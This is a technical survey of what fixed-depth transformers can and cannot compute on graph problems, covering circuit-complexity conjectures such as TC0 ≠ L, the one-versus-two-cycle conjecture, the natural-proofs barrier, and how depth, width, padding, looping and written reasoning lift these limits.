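Proving similar bounds for unmasked transformers with short tokens would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen and colleagues show this by simulating circuits whose gates' outputs depend only on how many of their inputs are 1, such as majority and parity gates. An unmasked transformer with 6h layers and Hmp = O((w/N)²) can simulate any such circuit with depth h, N inputs and w wires, provided the transformer's weights may differ between positions.

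Proving that a specific function needs Hmp of at least N^ε in an 18-layer unmasked transformer, for some constant ε > 0, would also prove that depth-three circuits of this kind need about N^(1+ε/2) wires to compute it. No nontrivial lower bound is currently known even for depth-three circuits with only O(N) wires. The triple-matching conjecture of Sanford and colleagues faces this obstacle, but the bounds for adjacency rows avoid it because each position starts with n bits.

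## Which unproven conjectures do the remaining claims rest on?

Lower bounds proved by counting bits don't depend on any conjecture, but they apply only to narrow models or particular prompt formats. For log-precision transformers of any polynomial width, the claims about connectivity and variable-size cliques depend on four unproven separations between complexity classes. A fifth conjecture, about parallel computers, implies a more precise bound for narrower models.

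### Four separations in order of strength

The classes are nested as TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP, so if TC0 differs from one of them, it also differs from every larger one. TC0 ≠ NC1 is therefore the strongest assumption, and each assumption in the table implies those below it.

| Assumption | What a log-precision transformer of fixed depth then cannot decide |
|---|---|
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | where a path leads in a five-row graph |
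| TC0 ≠ L | whether an undirected graph is connected, contains a cycle or is bipartite |
| TC0 ≠ NL | whether a directed graph has a path from s to t |
| TC0 ≠ NP | whether a graph has a clique of k vertices, when k is part of the input |

No one has proved any of the reverse implications. For example, if TC0 = NC1 but NC1 ≠ L, a threshold circuit could follow the path in every five-row graph but could not decide connectivity in general.

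TC0 ≠ NP is also weaker than P ≠ NP, because either P ≠ NP or TC0 ≠ P would imply it. A proof of P ≠ NP would make the clique result unconditional but leave the three results about paths and connectivity conditional.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that a fixed-depth transformer cannot always find the end of a chain in one step if TC0 ≠ NC1, but the weaker assumption TC0 ≠ L is enough. The input lists the edges of two directed chains and a starting vertex, and the model must name the last vertex of the chain that contains the starting vertex. The proof reduces the five-row problem to ORD, which asks which of two vertices comes first on a directed path, and then reduces ORD to the chain task. Kousha Etessami proved in 1997 that ORD is complete for L, so the reduction from ORD to the chain task alone gives the same result if TC0 ≠ L.

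Each assumption also has a uniform and a non-uniform version. To rule out a transformer that uses the same weights at every input length, it is enough to assume that uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve the problem. The theorem about chains allows different weights for each chain length, so it needs the stronger assumption that non-uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve the problem either.

### One cycle or two

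TC0 ≠ L implies that the number of layers needed for connectivity grows with input size, but it does not determine how fast. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture gives a rate. It concerns massively parallel computation, a model of data centres in which many machines share an input of size N and each can store only N^δ numbers, for some δ below 1. In each round, a machine can perform any computation on the data it holds, then send and receive as much data as fits in its memory.

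The input is a shuffled list of edges that form either one cycle of N vertices or two cycles of N/2 vertices. The conjecture is that polynomially many machines need at least on the order of log N rounds to tell which. A method that doubles the distance covered in each round solves the problem in that many rounds.

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues use the conjecture to show that transformers need a number of layers proportional to log N to decide connectivity, if their width times their number of heads is at most N^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0. The proof simulates each layer on parallel machines in a fixed number of rounds. For example, if N is a million and each position holds N^0.5 = 1,000 numbers, a machine with room for N^0.6, or about 4,000, can store all the numbers from one position.

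1. One machine for each pair of positions computes their attention score. Copying a vector to a million machines takes about ten rounds, because each machine can pass on four copies at a time.
2. The machines add up the weighted values for each position in groups of four, which takes another ten rounds or so.
3. One machine per position applies the feed-forward step.

The number of rounds depends on the exponents 0.5 and 0.6, but not on N. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could decide connectivity, it could be used to distinguish one cycle from two in a fixed number of rounds, which the conjecture rules out.

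The conjecture also implies NC1 ≠ L. An NC1 circuit has depth c log₂ N, which splits into c/δ blocks of depth δ log₂ N. Each output of a block depends on at most N^δ of the block's inputs, so one machine can compute it, and the machines can evaluate the whole circuit in a constant number of rounds. So under the conjecture, no NC1 circuit can distinguish one cycle from two, although a machine with logarithmic memory can do so by walking around a cycle and counting its vertices. Since NC1 contains TC0, the conjecture also implies TC0 ≠ L. It is not known to imply TC0 ≠ NC1, and none of the four separations is known to imply the conjecture.

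The two assumptions that lead to a connectivity result cover different models. The cycle conjecture allows feed-forward steps that compute any function, because it doesn't limit computation within a machine, but it requires the width to be below N. The assumption TC0 ≠ L allows any polynomial width, but it requires feed-forward steps that threshold circuits can compute.

### A conditional result stated as a fact

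Some papers leave out the assumption. In *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026) study questions that a model answers by following k labelled edges. They state a theorem that any transformer needs a number of layers at least proportional to k if k grows with the input. Their proof sketch names no conjecture, but it relies on "the observation that connectivity lies outside" TC0, which nobody has proved.

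Even if TC0 ≠ L, the argument shows only that the number of layers cannot stay constant. The sketch's rate of k rests on the claim that each layer extends a vertex's view by one edge. But when every position can attend to every other, each layer can double the number of steps covered, so 64 steps take about six layers rather than 64 if the vectors are wide enough. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity bound does not apply to the experiments, which use questions with at most three steps.

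### What is proved about threshold circuits

To place a problem outside TC0, a proof has to show that threshold circuits of every fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates to solve it. Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1987 that depth-two circuits of majority gates need exponential size to decide whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a 1 is odd. For directed graphs, this is the question of whether the number of 2-cycles is odd. A depth-three circuit can answer it with polynomially many gates by computing the AND of each pair of bits and then the parity of the results. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, no one has proved such a separation between greater depths.

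Lower bounds are difficult to prove even for depth-two circuits if the gates can give their inputs different weights. For example, a gate might output 1 when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3. Weights do not enlarge TC0, because majority circuits can simulate these gates with a constant-factor increase in depth. But all known lower bounds for weighted depth-two circuits are polynomial.

| Result | Lower bound at depth two | Problem |
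|---|---|---|
| Kane and Williams, 2016 | about N^1.5 gates and N^2.5 wires | an explicit function in P |
| Chen, Tal and Wang, March 2026 | N^(2.5−ε) gates | a problem in E^NP |
| Nag, August 2026 | about N³ wires, ignoring powers of log N | a problem in E^NP |

E^NP contains the problems that a machine can solve in 2^O(N) steps if it can get the answer to any NP question in one step, so the last two results do not concern ordinary graph problems. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on 2016 bounds that were below N² gates. The bound in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) holds at every sufficiently large input length, even for circuits that are right on only slightly more than half of the inputs.

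Kane and Williams proved similar polynomial bounds for depth-three circuits of majority gates, but no one has proved a superpolynomial bound for these circuits. The circuit that simulates a 12-layer log-precision transformer has depth greater than 111.

Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed in 2010 that, for problems that break down into smaller copies of themselves, a modest lower bound on circuit size would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held at every fixed depth. The five-row problem is one of these, because following a path through N columns amounts to combining N permutations. If a threshold circuit of some fixed depth could combine N permutations with N³ gates, then applying it to blocks of √N permutations, and again to the results, would take about N² gates at twice the depth. Repeating this a fixed number of times would bring the exponent close to 1 while keeping the depth constant.

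1. Divide the N permutations into N^0.9 blocks of N^0.1 each.
2. Apply the circuit to each block. This takes N^0.3 gates per block, or N^1.2 in total, and leaves N^0.9 permutations.
3. Repeat. Each round reduces the number of permutations by a factor of N^0.1, so after ten rounds only one is left.

The new circuit is ten times as deep but has only about N^1.2 gates. A proof that the five-row problem needs N^1.3 gates at every fixed depth would therefore rule out circuits with N³ gates. Smaller blocks extend the argument to any other polynomial, so the proof would show that TC0 ≠ NC1.

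The known lower bounds that hold at every depth fall just short of this. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that threshold circuits of depth d need about N^(1+a/2.41^d) wires to compute the parity of N bits, for some constant a. If a = 1, the bound for a million bits at depth five is less than 20 per cent above N, and the excess shrinks towards zero as the depth grows.

### The natural-proofs barrier

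Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a general reason for these difficulties in the 1990s. They called a lower-bound proof natural if it relies on a property of Boolean functions that meets three conditions:

1. No function with small circuits of the type in question has the property.
2. A noticeable share of all Boolean functions have it.
3. An algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in 2^N, the length of the function's table of values.

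The random-restriction proof for parity is natural. It uses the property that a function never becomes constant when all but a certain number of its input bits are fixed. With 20 input bits, there are about 189 million ways to fix ten, and an algorithm can check each one against the function's truth table. A random function is almost certain to have the property, because the chance that at least one of these choices makes it constant is less than 10^−299.

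Natural proofs against TC0 would break a kind of cryptography called a pseudorandom function family, a collection of functions, each chosen by a secret key, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random functions. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed such a family that TC0 circuits can compute. In a simplified version, the key is a list of numbers a₁, …, a_N, used with a base g and a prime p. For an input x, the function multiplies the aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1 to get an exponent e, and returns the remainder when g^e is divided by p. With the key 3, 5, 7, g = 2 and p = 23, the input 101 gives e = 21 and the output 12. The computation consists mainly of long products, which TC0 circuits can compute.

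If someone found a property that meets the three conditions for TC0, an attacker could use it to distinguish functions in Naor and Reingold's family from random functions, because no function in the family would have the property but a noticeable share of random functions would. Testing for the property takes 2^O(N) steps, but the key can be long enough that the family should withstand attacks of that length. If it does, no natural proof can show that any function lies outside non-uniform TC0, which obstructs the usual way to prove all four separations.

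The barrier itself depends on the unproven assumption that certain number-theoretic problems are hard. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson expects that some of the algorithms AI is now finding will break cryptosystems in current use (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). An attack on Naor and Reingold's functions would undermine this argument for the barrier, but it would not prove a lower bound.

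Diagonalization can avoid the barrier because it does not need a property that many functions share. It constructs a problem that every circuit in a class gets wrong on at least one input. In 2011, Ryan Williams combined diagonalization with a slightly faster algorithm for testing whether a circuit ever outputs 1, and proved that ACC0 circuits, which can count modulo a fixed number, cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. Chen, Tal and Wang use a related method at depth two. No one has found a suitable algorithm for depth-three threshold circuits of polynomial size, and non-uniform TC0 may still contain all of NEXP.

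*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* avoids the barrier by requiring the output to be an exact real number. The network must multiply the square roots of the primes that its input bits select. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, for example, the input 101 gives √10. The paper proves that a feed-forward network of width w and depth d can do this for N bits only if w^d is at least proportional to 2^N. But TC0 circuits can compute polynomially many digits of the answer, so the result does not give a hard yes-or-no question. The paper also shows that a comparable bound for yes-or-no answers, with weights of polynomial length, would place an explicit function outside TC0.

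### What the proofs of 2026 changed

As of early December 2026, no one has separated TC0 from NC1, L, NL or NP, or shown that it equals any of them. The year's major results in complexity theory affect the claims about transformers only slightly.

The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** was that satisfiability of formulas with n variables and three literals per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. The strong version was that the exponent approaches n as the clauses get longer. In October, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps for any fixed clause length, which refutes both. None of the five conjectures depends on either hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) cautions that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

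In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song also used the strong hypothesis to show that no algorithm can approximate attention over N positions in substantially fewer than N² steps if the entries of the query and key vectors are large enough. Their result concerns how fast a computer can run a transformer, not which problems a transformer can solve. It can no longer rely on the strong hypothesis, but nobody has shown it to be false.

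Many results of this kind can rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead. The orthogonal vectors problem is to choose one vector from each of two lists of n binary vectors so that the two have no 1 in the same place, as with 1010 and 0101. The conjecture is that this takes about n² steps even when the vectors have only O(log n) coordinates. Chukhin notes that the conjecture remains open and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to solve the problem faster, and proves a version of the conjecture for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, with slightly longer vectors.

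The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n integers add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that solving it takes about n² steps, but Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1% fewer steps for a million integers. The triple-matching conjecture of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky concerns a similar problem, but it is about the size of a transformer rather than the running time of an algorithm, so the faster algorithm is not evidence for or against it.

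**L = RL = BPL** was among the results that OpenAI released on 6 October, which Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes as 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. The equality makes TC0 ≠ L and its randomised version, TC0 ≠ RL, the same assumption. It does not affect the results for undirected connectivity, which was already known to be in L.

**VP ≠ VNP.** Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November that algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent. Boolean circuits can also inspect the individual bits of a number, so the result does not carry over to threshold circuits. Computational Complexity describes the Boolean analogue, still unproven, which says that polynomial-size circuits of depth O((log n)²) cannot compute every counting problem like the permanent. Proving it would put the permanent outside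 non-uniform TC0. Allender's theorem covers only uniform circuits, so such a proof would extend the impossibility result for the permanent to log-precision transformers with different weights for each input length.

The proof techniques may matter more than the theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that both proofs end with a diagonalization, which should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. After further lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform appeared the next day, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Those bounds also concern circuits that do arithmetic on whole numbers or real values, not threshold circuits.

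Lance Fortnow disagrees in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). He does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" and sees no good approach to one. Part of the difficulty, he argues, is that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of neural-network weights, fails on a problem such as clique.

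## How much extra depth, width, padding or written reasoning lifts the limits?

The limits on connectivity apply to models with a fixed number of layers that answer in one forward pass. A transformer can decide connectivity on every graph if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n, or if it writes enough intermediate steps. Padding tokens alone are not enough if TC0 ≠ L. Extra width is enough only if the feed-forward steps do the sequential work.

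### Depth: doubling the path length

Suppose a directed graph has vertices 1 to 9 and arrows 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and so on up to 8 → 9. A search that follows one arrow at a time needs eight steps to get from vertex 1 to vertex 9. The doubling method is faster. It first marks every pair (i, j) with an arrow from i to j. In each round, it also marks (i, j) if (i, k) and (k, j) are already marked for some k, which doubles the maximum length of the paths covered.

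| Round | Longest path covered | Pairs found, out of 36 | Farthest vertex reached from vertex 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 8 | 2, by an arrow |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 3, through 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 | 5, through 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 9, through 5 |

A shortest path in a graph with n vertices has at most n − 1 edges, so log₂ n rounds, rounded up, are always enough. This is 10 rounds for 1,000 vertices and 20 for a million.

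Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer with average-hard attention can carry out each round in two layers. The input consists of n² adjacency bits, n³ padding tokens, and the numbers s and t, written as s copies of one token and t copies of another.

1. The first 17 layers prepare the workspace. Each adjacency position works out its pair (i, j), and each padding position works out a triple (i, k, j). Most of these layers do integer division, because the coordinates are quotients and remainders of the position number.
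2. In the first layer of a round, padding position (i, k, j) looks up the current bits for (i, k) and (k, j) and computes their AND.
3. In the second layer, position (i, j) averages the results at the n padding positions (i, k, j), one for each k. It records a 1 if the average is above zero.
4. After the last round, one more layer looks up the bit for (s, t).

The model has 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. It uses the same two layers in every round and the same weights for every n, and it works for directed and undirected graphs. With 32 layers, it can run seven rounds, enough for any graph with up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, it can run 31 rounds, enough for about 2.1 billion vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a simpler formula, 2^((d−20)/2) vertices for d layers, which accounts for the rounding and gives only 64 vertices for 32 layers.

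Padding is a much tighter constraint than depth. A graph with 128 vertices needs 2,097,152 padding tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about 10^28. The number of layers limits how long a path the transformer can find. Seven rounds are enough to find every path of up to 128 edges, however many vertices the graph has.

NC1 circuits also have logarithmic depth, but they cannot decide undirected connectivity if NC1 ≠ L. A transformer layer, however, can do more than one level of two-input gates. In step 3, each position combines n midpoints at once, which takes about log n levels of such gates, so the whole computation corresponds to a circuit of two-input gates with depth proportional to (log n)².

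### Borrowing algorithms from parallel computers

The argument from the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture used parallel machines to simulate a transformer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a transformer can also simulate parallel machines, using R + 1 layers for R rounds of massively parallel computation.

Each position simulates one machine. Its feed-forward step does the machine's local work, and attention delivers the messages. A position attends equally to all positions that have sent it something and receives the average of their vectors, which also contain messages meant for others. Each sender therefore writes several copies of every message, labelled with its address, in different parts of its vector. Enough copies survive the averaging for the receiver to recover its own messages.

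This redundancy requires extra width. If each machine can store N^δ numbers, the width is about N^(4δ). The theorem is therefore useful only for δ below ¼, because at larger values the width reaches N and a single vector could hold the whole input. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues later reduced the width to N^(δ+ε) for any constant ε > 0.

Any fast parallel algorithm can be converted into a shallow transformer. For example, one algorithm finds the connected components of a graph in O(log D) rounds, where D is the largest distance between two connected vertices. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky convert it into a transformer with O(log D) layers and width N^ε that needs no padding. The input is a list of O(N) edges. If the cycle conjecture is true, no transformer of this width can handle long cycles with substantially fewer layers.

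Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues used the improved simulation to sort graph problems by the size of the transformer that can solve them. In the table, N is the number of vertices and edges, and the entries omit constant factors.

| Problem | Layers | Width | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting vertices or edges, finding a degree, looking up an edge | 1 | log N | none |
| Connectivity, minimum spanning forest | log N | N^ε | none |
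| Cycle detection, bipartiteness, planarity | log N | N^ε | polynomial |
| The same three problems | log N | N^(1/2+ε) | none |
| Shortest path, diameter, directed reachability | log N | N^(1/2+ε) | none |
| Counting triangles | log log N | N^ε | none for sparse graphs |

The problems in the fifth row are NL-complete, and those in the three rows above it are L-complete. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues left open whether padding could replace the extra width for the NL-complete problems. It can for directed reachability, at least with average-hard attention, because Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling construction keeps the width constant.

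### Width: gathering the graph in one vector

When each position starts with a row of the adjacency matrix, a wide enough model can collect the whole graph in a single vector. Yehudai and colleagues prove that two layers and a width proportional to n are enough to tell one cycle of n vertices from two cycles of n/2. Either graph has only n edges, so a vector of that width can hold them all. Each position writes its edges into its own part of a vector, attention adds these vectors together, and the feed-forward step computes the answer from the complete list.

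The result is surprising because, if the cycle conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers can solve this problem at width n^(1−ε). Yehudai and colleagues see this as a sign that lower bounds based on communication are brittle, since they no longer apply when the width is slightly larger.

A general graph can have about n²/2 edges, too many to list in a vector of length n. For this case Yehudai and colleagues use a compression method that Ahn, Guha and McGregor published in 2012. It first gives each vertex a vector with one coordinate for every pair of vertices. An edge appears as +1 in the vector of its lower-numbered end and as −1 in the vector of the other end. Adding the vectors for a group of vertices cancels the edges inside the group and keeps only those that connect it to the rest of the graph. For example, if a graph has a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3 and a further edge from 3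 to 4, the vectors for 1, 2 and 3 add up to zero everywhere except in the coordinate for the pair (3, 4).

A random linear map can shrink each of these vectors to a number of coordinates that is only a power of log n. Because the map is linear, adding the short vectors in a group gives the same result as shrinking the sum of the original vectors, and one can usually recover an edge that leaves the group from this result. All n short vectors fit into a width of n times a power of log n. The feed-forward step then merges groups along the recovered edges until no edge leaves any group. The graph is connected if only one group remains.

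Yehudai and colleagues only sketch a proof of this, because the random map works with high probability rather than always. The width needed for general connectivity therefore grows slightly faster than n, and the guarantee is weaker than for the two-cycle problem.

These constructions are compatible with the circuit results because they allow a more powerful feed-forward step. Yehudai and colleagues let that step compute any function of the vector at its position. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially, provided that threshold circuits can simulate its feed-forward steps and a machine with logarithmic memory can compute its weights. If TC0 ≠ L, no such transformer can decide connectivity.

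They add that their feed-forward networks need only polynomial size. But if connectivity is outside TC0, the depth of such a network must grow with n. In the method above, for example, the merging takes about log n rounds. The model has a constant number of attention layers, but it does this sequential work inside a feed-forward step.

With a width of n², one vector can hold the entire adjacency matrix, so under the same assumption a constant number of layers can solve any graph problem, including the NP-complete version of clique. These theorems measure how much information has to move between positions, but not how much computation is needed to process it.

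On that measure, some problems need more than linear width. Yehudai and colleagues study the task of checking whether a list of path fragments, each made of two successive edges, forms a cycle that uses every edge of a given graph exactly once. If the cycle conjecture is true, a model with a fixed number of layers needs a width of nearly n² for this task.

A width of about n^(2−1/k) is enough to count the copies of a k-vertex pattern, such as a k-clique, in a graph with n vertices. To count triangles in a graph with 1,000 vertices, the model can split the vertices into 10 groups of 100, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordered choices of three groups. Each of the 1,000 positions can then take one choice, collect the edges among its groups and count the triangles there. This needs a width of about 1,000^(5/3) = 100,000, compared with a million for the whole adjacency matrix. The running time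 of the feed-forward step still grows exponentially with k.

### Padding: room for a whole circuit

Padding adds positions to the sequence rather than coordinates to each vector. London and Kanade use these positions to simulate a circuit, with one padding token for each gate and one for each wire. The position encodings describe the circuit, and two transformer layers simulate each level of gates.

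1. In the first layer, each wire's token copies the value of the input bit or gate at which the wire starts.
2. In the second layer, each gate's token combines the values on its wires, and the feed-forward step turns the result into the gate's output.

The circuit for (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ has two gates and four wires, so it takes six padding tokens and four layers. At constant precision, a gate's token can detect whether any of its wires carries a 1, or whether any carries a 0, which is enough for OR and AND. At log precision, but not at constant precision, it can also count its wires, which is enough for majority. With polynomially many padding tokens and logarithmic width, the models can therefore solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision and those in TC0 at log precision.

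Svete and colleagues show that changing the type of attention or using a larger polynomial width does not change these two classes. At log precision, constant width is enough, and more precision does not help. They conjecture that padding is essential for models whose vectors hold only O(log N) bits. Without it, such models would be unable to solve some problems in AC0 or TC0, unless circuits of some fixed polynomial size can solve every problem in the class.

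Polynomial padding cannot take a model beyond these classes, because the longer input still passes through the same number of layers. At constant precision, Håstad's bound implies unconditionally that solving connectivity would require padding exponential in some power of n. At log precision, polynomial padding is not enough for connectivity if TC0 ≠ L.

Padding also lets a decoder-only transformer, which has a causal mask, simulate an unmasked one. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal simulate an unmasked transformer of K layers on N tokens with a masked one that has KN padding tokens. The padding forms K blocks of N positions, and block b computes layer b by attending to all of block b − 1. The mask doesn't hide block b − 1 because it comes earlier in the sequence.

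### Padding and looping together

Repeating a block of layers increases depth without adding weights. Complexity theorists describe the result using deeper versions of AC0 and TC0. For a whole number d, AC^d and TC^d circuits have polynomial size and depth proportional to (log N)^d. The union of these classes over all d is NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. With polynomial padding, the exact classes are as follows.

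| Repetitions of the block | Constant precision | Log precision |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number | AC0 | TC0 |
| log N | AC1 | TC1 |
| (log N)^d | AC^d | TC^d |
| any fixed power of log N | NC | NC |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the results for log precision, and Svete and colleagues proved those for constant precision, where the width must be at least logarithmic. The two papers use different uniformity conditions for the circuits, but these define the same classes when d ≥ 1, because circuits this deep can carry out any logarithmic-memory construction themselves. The proof that looped models can solve every problem in each class has three steps.

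1. With padding, a fixed number of layers can carry out the simple reductions that turn any problem in NL into st-connectivity.
2. Log N repetitions solve st-connectivity by the doubling method. The model can therefore solve every problem in NL, and so it can also compute anything that a machine with logarithmic memory can, including the circuit for a given input length.
3. Further repetitions evaluate this circuit, one level at a time.

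At constant precision, it is fully proved that looping helps with connectivity, because polynomial padding alone is not enough to solve the problem but looping about log N times is. The doubling method uses only AND and OR, so it doesn't require counting, but the position encodings must supply the coordinates.

Even with looping, a transformer can solve only problems in NC if the number of repetitions is a power of log N. If NC ≠ P, it cannot solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit given as input. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of these models, accordingly describes padding as workspace and repetition as sequential depth.

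### Written reasoning

In a chain of thought, the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next, so a chain of T tokens takes T sequential forward passes. How much this extends what the model can compute depends on T.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a logarithmic number of written reasoning steps does not take transformers beyond TC0. If the model chooses between two tokens at each step and writes 2 log₂ n of them, there are only n² possible chains. A threshold circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the model would have written each token given the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. The argument needs a fixed vocabulary. If every vertex had its own token, there would be about n^(2 log₂ n) chains, which is too many to check.

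By contrast, repeating a layer log n times solves connectivity. Each repetition updates the vectors at all positions and passes them to the next repetition, while each written token adds only a few bits that later steps can use.

A **linear** number of written steps is enough to follow a path. In a five-row graph, the model can write down its current row after each column, which solves an NC1-complete problem one lookup at a time. If every vertex has at most one outgoing arrow, the model can write down each vertex it reaches, which solves an L-complete problem. On the path with eight edges, this takes eight steps, compared with three rounds of doubling.

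For hard attention, chains of this length are often unavoidable. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a chain for the parity of N bits needs at least a constant multiple of N tokens. The proof starts from a stronger form of Hahn's theorem, which says that one can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that every vector depends on at most c of the remaining bits. In a model with L layers of H heads, fixing at most cHL more bits is then enough to determine one token of the chain. If the chain were much shorter than N, one could determine every token and the answer while some input bits were still free, which is impossible because parity depends on every bit.

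Hard-attention transformers provably need at least about |E| log |V| tokens of written reasoning to decide reachability in a directed graph without cycles, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of vertices. This bound is proportional to the length of the edge list in bits. Such bounds don't always apply to softmax transformers, since some of them compute parity without any written reasoning.

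Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, obtain a similar bound from a different restriction. In their model, wherever the prompt is split, the later part has access to only a fixed number of bits about the earlier part and a fixed number of its tokens. They prove that reachability in a graph with m edges then takes at least a constant multiple of m reasoning tokens. Their best construction under realistic restrictions uses O(n²) tokens. In their experiments, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on reachability grew roughly linearly with problem size.

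The restriction is a hypothesis about what language models do reliably, and transformers in general need not satisfy it. For instance, it implies that computing majority takes a number of reasoning tokens linear in the input length, although a single attention head can compute majority with none. The linear growth in GPT-5.2's reasoning is consistent with the hypothesis, but it could also occur because the model tends to work through the input item by item.

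With a **polynomial** number of reasoning steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The model can simulate a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time, and a computer can run the model for polynomially many steps in polynomial time. Constant precision is enough. Ma and Sojoudi credit Li and colleagues with proving that a model can compute any circuit of T gates in T steps by writing the value of one gate at each step. If the weights may differ for each input length, the class becomes P/poly, the problems that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can solve.

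A polynomial number of padding tokens makes the input as long as a polynomial-length chain of thought does, but gives only AC0 or TC0. Padding tokens are known in advance, so the model can process them all in a single pass, and none can build on the result of an earlier pass. Even a polynomial-length chain of thought cannot solve clique when k is part of the input, unless P = NP.

Some models feed a vector, called a continuous thought, back into the input instead of a written token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows that continuous thoughts solve directed reachability efficiently. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) explains that one thought can represent several candidate vertices or paths at once, so the model does not have to choose a single branch. A thought can represent every vertex within a certain distance of s, and the next thought extends that distance by one edge. The vector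 needs at least n bits to represent any possible subset of the n vertices, so this method also relies on width.

### When a model can do without its chain

In principle, a model does not need a chain of thought if a shallow circuit can solve the task. He et al. make this precise by defining a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that circuits of some fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on a given distribution of inputs. They prove that if a model's chain is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain, such as filler tokens, the model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, no matter how the model was trained.

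The main test task is to multiply a sequence of random even permutations of five objects, which amounts to following all the paths in a random five-row graph. Accuracy is limited to that of guessing, 1 in 60. This limit depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 for threshold circuits, but holds without any conjecture for constant-precision models.

Two further theorems show that the sequential work lies in writing the chain. If a model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling, no shallow circuit can generate chains that closely resemble the model's. Given a finished chain, however, a shallow circuit can extract the answer with at least the model's accuracy. For example, finding a long path may take many steps, but if the chain lists the path's vertices in order, an AC0 circuit can check all the edges at once.

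He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to multiply permutations and similar sequences. The models were always right on up to 128 elements when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than guessing when they didn't. The same thing happened on versions of the task that threshold circuits can solve. Circuit complexity gives only an upper limit on what a transformer can do without written reasoning, and a model that has learned to rely on such reasoning may fall far below that limit.

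In the same experiment on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. The best accuracy a shallow circuit could reach on these benchmarks is unknown, so the losses show how heavily the models depend on their chains but do not rule out a shallow circuit that solves the same problems.

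## Do the proofs apply to a real model on real graphs?

The lower bounds concern a model that must answer correctly in one forward pass on every graph of every size. A deployed language model has a maximum input length, computes with 16-bit numbers, receives mostly ordinary graphs and usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each difference affects which conclusions apply to the deployed model.

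### A longest input

A deployed model has a maximum input length, so a lookup table of fixed size can reproduce all its answers. Every deployed model is therefore in AC0, but so is every other function with finitely many inputs. Membership in AC0 therefore doesn't help determine which graph problems the model can solve within its context.

He et al. avoid this problem when they define a task's ceiling. They fix the circuits' depth and the exponent of their size before letting the inputs grow.

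A useful statement about graphs with 100 vertices would need numbers for depth, size and error, such as that every transformer with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 is wrong on at least 1 per cent of some test set. The known lower bounds are far too weak for this. A 12-layer hard-attention transformer corresponds to a circuit of depth 135, and at that depth Beame's version of the parity bound exceeds a trillion gates only for inputs of more than 10^379 bits. There is no comparable bound for threshold circuits.

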